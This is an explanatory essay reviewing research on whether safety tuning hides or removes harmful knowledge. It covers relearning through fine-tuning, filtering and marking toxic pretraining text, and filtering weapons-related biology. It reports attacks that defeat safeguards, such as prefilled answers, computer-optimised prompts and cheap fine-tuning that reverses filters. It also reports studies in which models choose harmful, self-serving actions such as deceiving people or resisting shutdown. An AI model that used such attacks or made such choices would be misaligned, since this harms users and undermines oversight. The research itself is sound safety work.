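The best argument that tuning leaves harmful knowledge in place is how quickly harmful answers return with further training. Ten examples can't teach a model about malware, fraud and nine other kinds of prohibited activity. If the model can answer questions on all eleven after training on ten examples, it must have contained most of the information already, and the new training mainly made it stop refusing.

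This doesn't show that the knowledge came from harmful text. For *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on texts about an artificial world of medical facts. The texts could state what a compound does, including that it causes heart failure, but the researchers removed every text that went from a harmful outcome to a compound that causes it. The models learned to refuse requests for such compounds, but they gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the researchers supplied the start of the answer, and 43.2% after further training on harmless data. They had worked out which compounds cause a harmful outcome from texts describing what each compound does. Real models could do the same with ordinary chemistry or biology, so a harmful answer may return even if no document in the corpus ever contained it.

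With enough data and computing power, anyone can teach a model almost anything, so relearning is good evidence that an ability survived tuning only if a similar model that never had the ability takes much longer to learn it. If a tuned model starts writing abuse again after 10 examples, and a similar model that has never seen abuse needs 10,000, the tuned model has probably kept something. If both need about 10, the recovery is little evidence of what tuning left behind. Most of the studies above lack this second model. Researchers who filter dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data can make this comparison and use it to measure how durable their filtering is.

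A model has to recognise abuse to refuse to write it, so retained knowledge of harmful text isn't necessarily a failure of tuning. Tuning seems to build on that ability. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that the internal states produced by safe and unsafe requests form separate clusters in the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that tuned models also recognise harm in their own answers. The further a model got into a harmful answer, the more clearly its internal state marked the text as harmful, but this showed up mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model can recognise harm and still not act on it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some toxic text in pretraining gives a model a clearer concept of toxicity, which makes toxic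 behaviour easier to control afterwards.

Some researchers are nevertheless trying to erase the internal patterns. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of paired data as DPO but train the model until a second network can't distinguish its internal states on toxic text from those on harmless text. On the main test, toxicity in GPT-2 small fell to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. The team reports that the edited models also resisted relearning toxicity from either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, where earlier methods failed. This suggests that preference data can do more than hide a behaviour, but the largest model tested was Gemma 2B.

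Erasure of this kind might do harm that Sepahvand and colleagues' tests wouldn't reveal. They judged usefulness by how well the models predicted and continued Wikipedia text. A model that no longer distinguishes toxic from harmless text internally could do well on those tests and still moderate content poorly, or fail to notice when a user is being abusive.

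## Experiments that change how much toxic text a model is trained on

If feedback tuning mostly suppresses what a model has learned from harmful text, changing the training text might work better. Researchers have tested this by training otherwise similar models on different versions of a corpus. Removing toxic text makes a base model less toxic, but it doesn't reliably make the finished model safer. In several experiments, models trained on harmful text in some form ended up behaving better than models trained without it.

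### Filtering by toxicity score

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on text that varied in age, source, quality and toxicity. To vary toxicity, they took a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter, scored the documents with Perspective API, and removed those above a threshold, trying five thresholds in all. They also tried the word-list filter itself and an inverse filter that removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

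The table gives scores on RealToxicityPrompts, where higher means more toxic output. The last two columns give the percentage change from the unfiltered model in how well each model detected toxic text and answered questions.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity, harmless prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
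| Least toxic 8% | 92% | 49.6 | 87.8 | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 41.8 | 84.6 | – | – |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9 | 84.3 | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3 | 81.1 | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8 | 71.3 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | 65.2 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | 55.0 | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxicity on harmless prompts but removed 39% of the corpus. A threshold of 0.5 seems like a better tradeoff. It lowered toxicity on harmless prompts by 28% and each of the other two abilities by about 2%. The word list kept slightly more text than the 0.5 threshold and did slightly worse on toxicity, with scores of 31.8 and 74.7.

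Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on labelled examples before testing how well they detected toxicity, but this training did not fully restore the ability lost to filtering. Most of the loss at the strictest threshold came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to fool classifiers. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's last round of examples, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen. A model that has seen little abuse can apparently still learn to recognise ordinary abuse from examples, but has more trouble with difficult cases.

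The drop in question answering is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues point out that it may reflect having less text to train on. That can't be the only cause, because the inverse filter also removed text and the model got better at answering questions. But pretraining is expensive, so the team trained each version only once, and differences of a percent or two could be chance.

Quality filtering had the opposite effect on toxicity. Removing the text that a classifier rated worst improved most question-answering scores but made the models' output 7% to 11% more toxic. One likely reason is that well-written text can still be toxic. In the Pile, books scored high for quality but were also the most toxic source, and leaving them out lowered toxic output by 6%. However, removing the best-rated text also raised toxicity by about 10%, which the team couldn't explain. A developer who filters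 only for quality therefore can't assume that the base model will be less toxic.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers use pretraining to make models good at recognising toxicity, and rely on later methods to stop them producing it. Meta gave a similar reason for leaving toxic text in Llama 2's corpus. But the researchers tested only the pretraining step, because they didn't tune the models against toxicity.

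### Adding toxic text on purpose

Kenneth Li and colleagues did test both halves, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive posts. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Keeping the C4 text constant avoided a problem with filtering experiments, in which the less toxic models also get a smaller amount of clean text. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

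Before tuning, models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output. With 10% 4chan text in the training data, the average toxicity score on ToxiGen prompts was 49.50 out of 100, compared with 41.40 with none. On RealToxicityPrompts, the scores were 46.08 and 31.15. After the team tuned the models on ordinary public datasets, the model trained with 4chan text produced less toxic output than the one trained without it.

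| Share of 4chan text | ToxiGen after SFT | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

DPO only slightly lowered the ToxiGen score of the model trained without 4chan text, from 41.40 to 38.86. The model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic before DPO but much less toxic afterward, as its score fell from 49.50 to 27.45. Adding more 4chan text brought little further benefit, and at 20% the scores got worse again.

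The formula for feedback tuning doesn't predict this reversal, because with the same reward gap, the model that starts worse should finish worse. So the same preference data must have had a stronger effect on the second model, at least on the test prompts. This is a reason to doubt that the benefits of filtering and tuning simply multiply.

Li and colleagues think the cause is how the network represents toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i, whose direction is the unit vector vᵢ, as its largest overlap with any other concept:

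Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Entanglement ranges from 0, when a concept has a direction to itself, to 1, when it shares one completely. If toxicity shares a direction with common, harmless concepts, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs those concepts. The team first tested the idea on a toy network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, so some patterns had to overlap by at least 0.43. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the group became more common.

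The evidence from the real models is weaker. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none, but the difference was statistically significant. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads whose classifiers were unusually accurate, and these heads are the most useful for controlling the model's output.

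They also steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during text generation. At settings that damaged general text prediction about equally, the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 8.19 on ToxiGen (lower is better), and the model trained with none scored 19.82. But on RealToxicityPrompts the scores were 14.28 and 13.33, so the advantage disappeared. The DPO results are more convincing because the model with 4chan text did much better on both tests and predicted text almost as well.

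It isn't clear whether adding 4chan text would still help if the tuning were better. The DPO data, UltraFeedback, covers general preferences between answers. When Li, Yong and Bach used preference pairs that specifically targeted toxicity, DPO sharply reduced toxic output in two models of similar size, without any added 4chan text. Toxic training text may help mainly when the tuning data is weak.

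The choice of 4chan also limits how far the result generalizes. Its posts have a distinctive style, which a model may easily learn to separate from other writing and avoid. Abuse in ordinary web pages is less distinctive. C4 also contains some toxic pages, so even the 0% model was trained on some toxic text. And 10% is far more than most audits find in a crawl. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model benefits from training on some concentrated abuse than that a developer should leave a crawl unfiltered. All of these results come from small models trained on less than 0.5% as much text as Olmo 3.

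Adding toxic text to the training data did little to help models resist deliberate attacks. Without steering, computer-optimised prompts drew harmful answers 80% of the time from the model trained on no 4chan text and 82% of the time from the model trained on 10% 4chan text. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, but with only 200 prompts, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

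### Marking harmful text

A developer who wants a model to know about abuse without imitating it can also keep toxic text in the training data and mark it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this on models with 124 million parameters. An automatic classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The models learned what kind of text follows each marker. To get clean output, the researchers had the model generate text starting from the "good" marker.

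After ordinary pretraining, the models' unprompted output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Training with markers cut this to 0.0011, about one thirteenth as much, and the model guessed the last word of a passage just as well. Filtering out the worst documents was the second-best method for toxicity. Korbak and colleagues also tested the methods on avoiding personal details and on writing tidy Python code. On both, filtering moved the model's output furthest from GPT-3's, which the team used as a rough sign of lost ability.

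Models that got the markers only in the second half of training, or only in the last tenth, ended up clearly more toxic than models that had them throughout. This suggests that teaching a model the difference between good and bad text from the start is easier than correcting it afterwards. The result is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because the later training used the same markers rather than reinforcement learning.

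The results also call for caution because the same classifier marked the training text and graded the output, and because models trained on the marked text can still produce the bad text. When InstructGPT searched for prompts that would draw out offensive replies, the replies kept getting worse over ten rounds with no sign of levelling off, although they remained up to ten times less toxic than those of an ordinary model.

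### Rewriting harmful text and adding better examples

The 2025 project *Safety Pretraining* combined filtering and marking with a third approach, rewriting harmful pages. Pratyush Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. For example, a bare web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

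They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, then gave each the same supervised safety tuning. They then trained each model a little more on school mathematics problems, because even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this last step.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
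| --- | --- |
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 23.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the final model slightly less safe than leaving everything in. The team attributes this to the model not learning how to respond to unsafe text if it never sees any. That fits the 4chan experiment, but a five-point difference could partly reflect chance, and keeping only pages that score 0 also discards a lot of useful text. The improvement from the added material is larger and more convincing. Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but by these figures the lessons added about two points, while the rewritten pages added ten and the refusals more than eight.

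Rewriting can't remove harmful information that a model infers. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Jinhan Li and colleagues also tested rewriting in their artificial medical world, and found that turning the texts that named a compound for causing harm into warnings worked less well than removing them. When the researchers supplied the start of an answer, the model gave harmful information 43.0% of the time after rewriting and 30.6% after removal. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome almost eliminated the problem, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The warnings came from a template and still named the dangerous compound, so they were cruder than the rewritten web pages.

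*Alignment Pretraining* reports a larger experiment on a different kind of unwanted behaviour. Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be shut down, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant has to choose between two actions, one of which is harmful but useful to the AI. Only some of the scenarios had matching documents in the synthetic training data.

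| Pretraining text | Harmful choice, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choice, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Synthetic stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Synthetic stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, but adding good examples helped far more, even though they made up only about 1% of the text. Removing the bad examples as well brought no clear further benefit. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and then rejects it, so they teach the model about both the harmful option and the right response. A model that has read nothing about such situations has little information about how to respond to them.

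The drop from 45% to 9% probably overstates the effect on real behavior. The researchers generated thousands of documents for each scenario in the first column, which came close to training the model on the test itself. The second column is a fairer test because it had no matching documents, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format. Choosing the good option in a two-choice question is also easier than behaving well during a long task. The added text lowered scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

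These differences partly survived SFT and DPO. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra stories of badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one after tuning, though it had started out worse on the first set of scenarios. Kenneth Li and colleagues found the same reversal with 4chan text, in a smaller model and for another kind of behaviour. But some versions that added the bad stories later in training stayed worse after tuning.

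Good examples helped even when they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training. After tuning, the resulting model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. A developer could try this on an existing base model without paying for a new one. However, the tuning data mostly covered misuse and toxicity, not the deception and power-seeking in the test, so tuning aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap.

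### Resistance to attack and further training

Supervised safety tuning can hide large differences between base models. In *Safety Pretraining*, the ordinary base model complied with 44.1% of harmful prompts, and the one trained with all the added material complied with 28.8%. After safety tuning, the rates were 1.6% and 0.7%. After further training on mathematics, they rose to 38.8% and 23.0%.

The project's headline result is lower still, at about 8%, because it includes a special way of generating text. The team had scattered a warning tag through the harmful passages in the pretraining text. When the finished model writes, the system discards the half of several possible continuations that are most likely to lead to the tag. When the team introduced the tag only during later tuning, the figure was about 30%. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when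 introduced early, though again neither team compared early labels with RLHF.

Jinhan Li and colleagues found that the resulting model was still easy to attack. It refused almost all direct requests, but often failed to refuse when they supplied the start of a harmful answer or added computer-optimised text to the request. After they fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time, and still more than 60% of the time with the special generation method.

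Their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, trains a model to check its own writing. A small guard model reads the pretraining text in segments of up to about 100 words and adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each. A marker that normally ends a document follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The team added similar verdicts to the answers in the supervised stage. The finished model keeps assessing what it has just written, which should help with the problem of refusals that depend only on the first few words.

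In the artificial medical world, this reduced harmful answers to 7.6% when the researchers supplied the start of the answer, and to 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning, without lowering accuracy on safe questions. They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. It resisted every attack they tried better than an ordinary model and the one from *Safety Pretraining* did.

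The researchers also tested whether the verdicts had to be in the pretraining text. A model that saw them only in the supervised stage caught 80.4% of unsafe answers. One that saw them in both stages caught 91.2%, with slightly more false alarms, and lost the ability much more slowly when fine-tuned on harmful examples. Including the verdicts in pretraining therefore helped, at least at this size. In further tests on models with up to 4 billion parameters, the version without pretraining verdicts improved quickly at classification as size increased, so the advantage may be smaller in the much larger models that most people use.

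The protection against fine-tuning also depends on the developer controlling the fine-tuning process. In the main tests, the developer mixed about 30 of the original tuning examples into the customer's data and made the model begin each answer with a safety check. The rate of harmful answers was then 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without those two measures. Like Qi and colleagues' protected fine-tuning, these measures don't help once the weights are public.

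### Removing examples from the tuning data

Filtering the tuning data instead would take much less work, since there is so much less of it. It might also seem more direct, because if an unwanted behavior appears during SFT, a developer might hope to find and delete the examples responsible. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of the Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

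This often fails in practice. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), a follow-up by Josh Engels and colleagues at the same company, gives seven possible reasons, according to PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind Explores Why SFT Filters Fail for LLM Safety*. One is ordinary generalisation, in which the model picks up the habit from examples that don't openly show it. Another is subliminal learning, in which harmless-looking text from one model passes that model's traits to another. A third is that tuning selects a persona, a character the model has already learned, and the habit comes with it.

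Work on a small-scale version of Olmo 3's supervised stage points towards the third explanation. Researchers ranked the tuning examples by how much each seemed to encourage a habit, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They removed the top 10% or 25% and trained the model again, which usually worked no better than removing examples at random. The main exception was refusing requests, which seemed to depend on particular examples. Even training only on coding problems brought out many of the same habits. The ranking methods did work when the researchers had mixed in a known set of bad examples.

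Most of these habits concern the style of a chatbot's answers, so the result may not apply to abusive language. Anthropic's public preference data contains openly toxic answers that raters preferred, and removing such answers from tuning data is still a sensible precaution. But a model tuned on the filtered data may still produce toxic text, because some of the behavior that appears during tuning was already in the base model.

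### Where the experiments agree

All of these experiments support the idea that pretraining text affects behaviour in ways that later training doesn't fully erase. Their results differ on whether filtering is better than doing nothing. It clearly helped in the tests by Longpre, Korbak and their colleagues and in *Alignment Pretraining*, but it hurt in *Safety Pretraining*. Part of the difference may come from when the researchers measured. Filtering looks best in a base model, which imitates the text it was trained on. After tuning, a model also needs to recognise what it should avoid, and a strict filter can remove the examples that would teach it this.

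In studies that compared filtering out harmful text with teaching the model how to regard it, the better teaching methods usually outperformed filtering. Labels, explanations, refusals and examples of good conduct all give the model information it wouldn't get if the text were deleted. In a sense, these methods move part of feedback tuning into pretraining, where the model sees far more varied text.

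These results give only weak support for using uncurated data. To label or rewrite harmful pages, a developer must first find them with the same kind of classifier that a filter uses, which tends to misjudge minority dialects. Only the 4chan experiment, which used the most extreme source, suggests that simply adding more toxic text can help. None of the experiments used RLHF with a reward model, and the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much of the advantage would remain after the far heavier tuning of a leading product.

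The case for keeping harmful text in the training data is also weaker for some kinds of harm, because a model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon even if it was never trained on the instructions.

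## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge before training

A model can know slurs without using them against anyone, which is usually what developers want. An occasional failure does limited damage, because a user who tricks the model into writing an insult learns nothing new. But a user who gets past a refusal to share dangerous technical knowledge may learn it after a single success, and nobody can undo that. A model that has this knowledge is safe only as long as it refuses to share it, and feedback-tuned models can stop refusing after a little further training.

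Some researchers have tried to stop models from learning dangerous facts by removing them from the training data. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, because the developer can't monitor requests or block answers once the weights are public.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage filter to remove weapons-related biology from training data. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

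1. A language model listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, and a plain text search looked for those terms in the corpus. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need further checks and went straight into the training set.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those that seemed to be about the unwanted subjects.

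Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the text search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main corpus. Because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, a filtered model's lower score can't be due to less training.

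Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where chance is 25%. To measure knowledge instead of test-taking skill, the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored about at chance on that version. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models with the best safeguard added after training. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests outside biology.

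The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, over about 10,000 steps. For comparison, they did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects. Circuit breaking is probably a stronger defense than feedback tuning, because it targets the knowledge itself and not just whether the model answers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-broken ones. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

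The models protected by circuit breaking needed far less training to recover the dangerous knowledge than the models trained on filtered data needed to learn it, so the circuit-breaking models must have retained much of it. Most studies of relearning lack this comparison.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training text, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge for filtering to remove. The team stopped training it when it scored 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, barely better than always picking the longest answer.

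They also tried teaching the models false biology, using a language model to rewrite the 24,453 source documents with errors. This gave no clear protection beyond filtering and often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that the models still learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess better.

### Anthropic's paired models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a smaller effect at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on text from which a classifier had removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the removed text with examples from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples.

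Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The remaining 5.8 points may partly reflect test-taking skill. Performance on natural science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

The gap between the two experiments may come from how much text each team was willing to lose. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which no useful ability fell significantly. They left open whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter had removed.

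The team's results with classifiers show that developers can choose the wrong filter if they check only the classifier's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, had the best F1 score on a set of synthetic documents, 0.96 against 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second step after the small model. The language model trained on the resulting text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filtering. The team suspects the cause is that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

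### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out a whole document discards useful text when only one paragraph is unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving biology, the most closely related field.

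One experiment used a sparse autoencoder to find which tokens in a sample were about medicine, then trained a classifier that needed little compute on those labels. In one version, the language model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

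Filtering also had more effect on larger models. The largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 30 times less. The 7,000 figure is probably partly extrapolated, since by the usual scaling rule the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

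These models could still learn to refuse, even though filtering out toxic text can leave a model worse at recognising toxicity. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to notice that a subject is unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are abusive. But the filtered models' lack of medical knowledge also made them worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make such a model refuse one removed subject and discuss another.

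The fine-tuning results are less favourable to document filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, while undoing token removal took 13 times as much.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. They removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text each model then had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

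| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone. It had little effect on how well the model predicted general text, but the model did worse on biology questions. Very little text was needed to undo either method. One book's worth of medical text was enough to undo document filtering, and about 20 books' worth undid suppression.

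These figures look far worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which are much of what makes them predictable, well before it learns their facts. Glarou and Jaggi found some sign of this. Long after the suppressed models could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered models could, they still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone.

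### The protein-model study

The clearest contrary evidence comes from biological models. A protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, much as a text model learns to predict words, and scientists use such models to predict the effects of mutations. Developers often release the weights. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some have cited filtering to justify the release.

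Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested that safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which AISI published in October. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As with text, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Scaling up from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions of the effects of viral mutations only 36% as much with filtering as without it. On other proteins, the improvement was 99% as large.

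Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. It slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins, but that might not matter to an attacker. Even without viral data, fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original shortfall on viral mutations.

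Wei, Siegel and Henderson reached a similar conclusion about genome models in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes such filtering as slowing or deterring attackers rather than blocking them.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the text filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 in computing, provided the attacker already had suitable text. Text filtering lasts longer mainly because that text is harder to get than protein sequences. Most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, in a standard format and labelled by virus, so anyone can reassemble what the developer removed. To do the same for weapons knowledge, someone would have to find, check and organise a large body of technical writing. A person with the expertise to do that well may not need much help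 from the model.

The tests also measure different abilities. A protein model counts as having recovered when it can predict sequences related to those it has just trained on, while a text model has to answer questions about particular facts. The models also differ in how much removed knowledge they can infer from the remaining data. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the protein models' performance fell mainly on those families, so the models had evidently learned little about one family from the others. A text model can work out some missing facts from ordinary science, as *Beyond Safe Data* showed in its artificial medical world.

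The protein results are partly encouraging. The amount of training needed for recovery rose steeply with model size, from almost none in the two smallest models, and it also rose as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell with size in text models. Each protein model was trained only once, so the exact trend is uncertain, but the removed knowledge might be harder to restore in much larger models.

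### Objections and replies

Critics often object that filtering out enough to reduce the danger would also make the model less useful to scientists, because the same facts serve medicine and weapons. In these experiments, the damage was mostly small but affected the subjects closest to the removed material. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, and Glarou and Jaggi's suppression lowered them too. A more capable model could probably infer more from what remains, so a developer might have to remove a wider range of science.

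One reply, proposed by Rathi and Radford, is to give the public a filtered model and approved users a complete one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the removed text. This would spare most researchers the loss, but the developer would have to decide who counts as a researcher. It works only for models that the developer keeps on its own servers, because anyone can copy a public file.

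Filtering also does little if the model can look up what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. The researchers reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. This argument is only partly convincing, because finding a paper is often easier than understanding it, and language models explain papers well.

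Combining methods helps more. When the team added circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model resisted answering even when given the abstract. But no combination they tried held up when the model was fine-tuned and then questioned with the abstract supplied. Rathi and Radford point to another advantage of filtering for models on the developer's servers, which is that a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject writes more about it, giving a monitoring system more to detect.

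Finally, classifiers miss some dangerous documents, and a large model may learn a good deal from those few. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls good labels at scale the critical challenge for this approach. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their labels, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. They found that removing far more text can compensate for a poor classifier if the model is large enough to learn the useful subjects from what is left, though this somewhat reduced general performance in their experiments.

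*Beyond Data Filtering* instead tries to confine the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters afterwards. Harmful documents that the classifier missed tend to update the same parameters. The paper cites an earlier version of this method that still worked when only half of the harmful samples were labeled.

So far, filtering has become more effective as models grow. If a few missed documents were enough to teach a model the removed knowledge, one would expect the opposite. However, the largest of these text models had 6.9 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in more capable ones.

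### Where filtering beats feedback tuning

Filtering out toxic text gave mixed results in finished models, while filtering out technical knowledge has worked fairly consistently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up toxicity, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, from all sorts of text because these tendencies don't depend on precise information, as technical knowledge does, and that technical facts appear in relatively few documents. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that those trained on filtered text weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. The explanation fits the evidence well, but it rests on comparing different studies. A direct test would filter both kinds of text from the same corpus and measure both effects.

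On this evidence, filtering works better than feedback tuning for specialised knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, especially in open-weight models. Feedback tuning leaves that knowledge in the weights, where a few examples can make it available again. Filtering forces an attacker to find good training text, which is difficult for some subjects, though not for protein sequences, which are mostly public. Filtering should also work better for private details such as phone numbers, which are also precise and often appear on few pages, but these experiments didn't test that.

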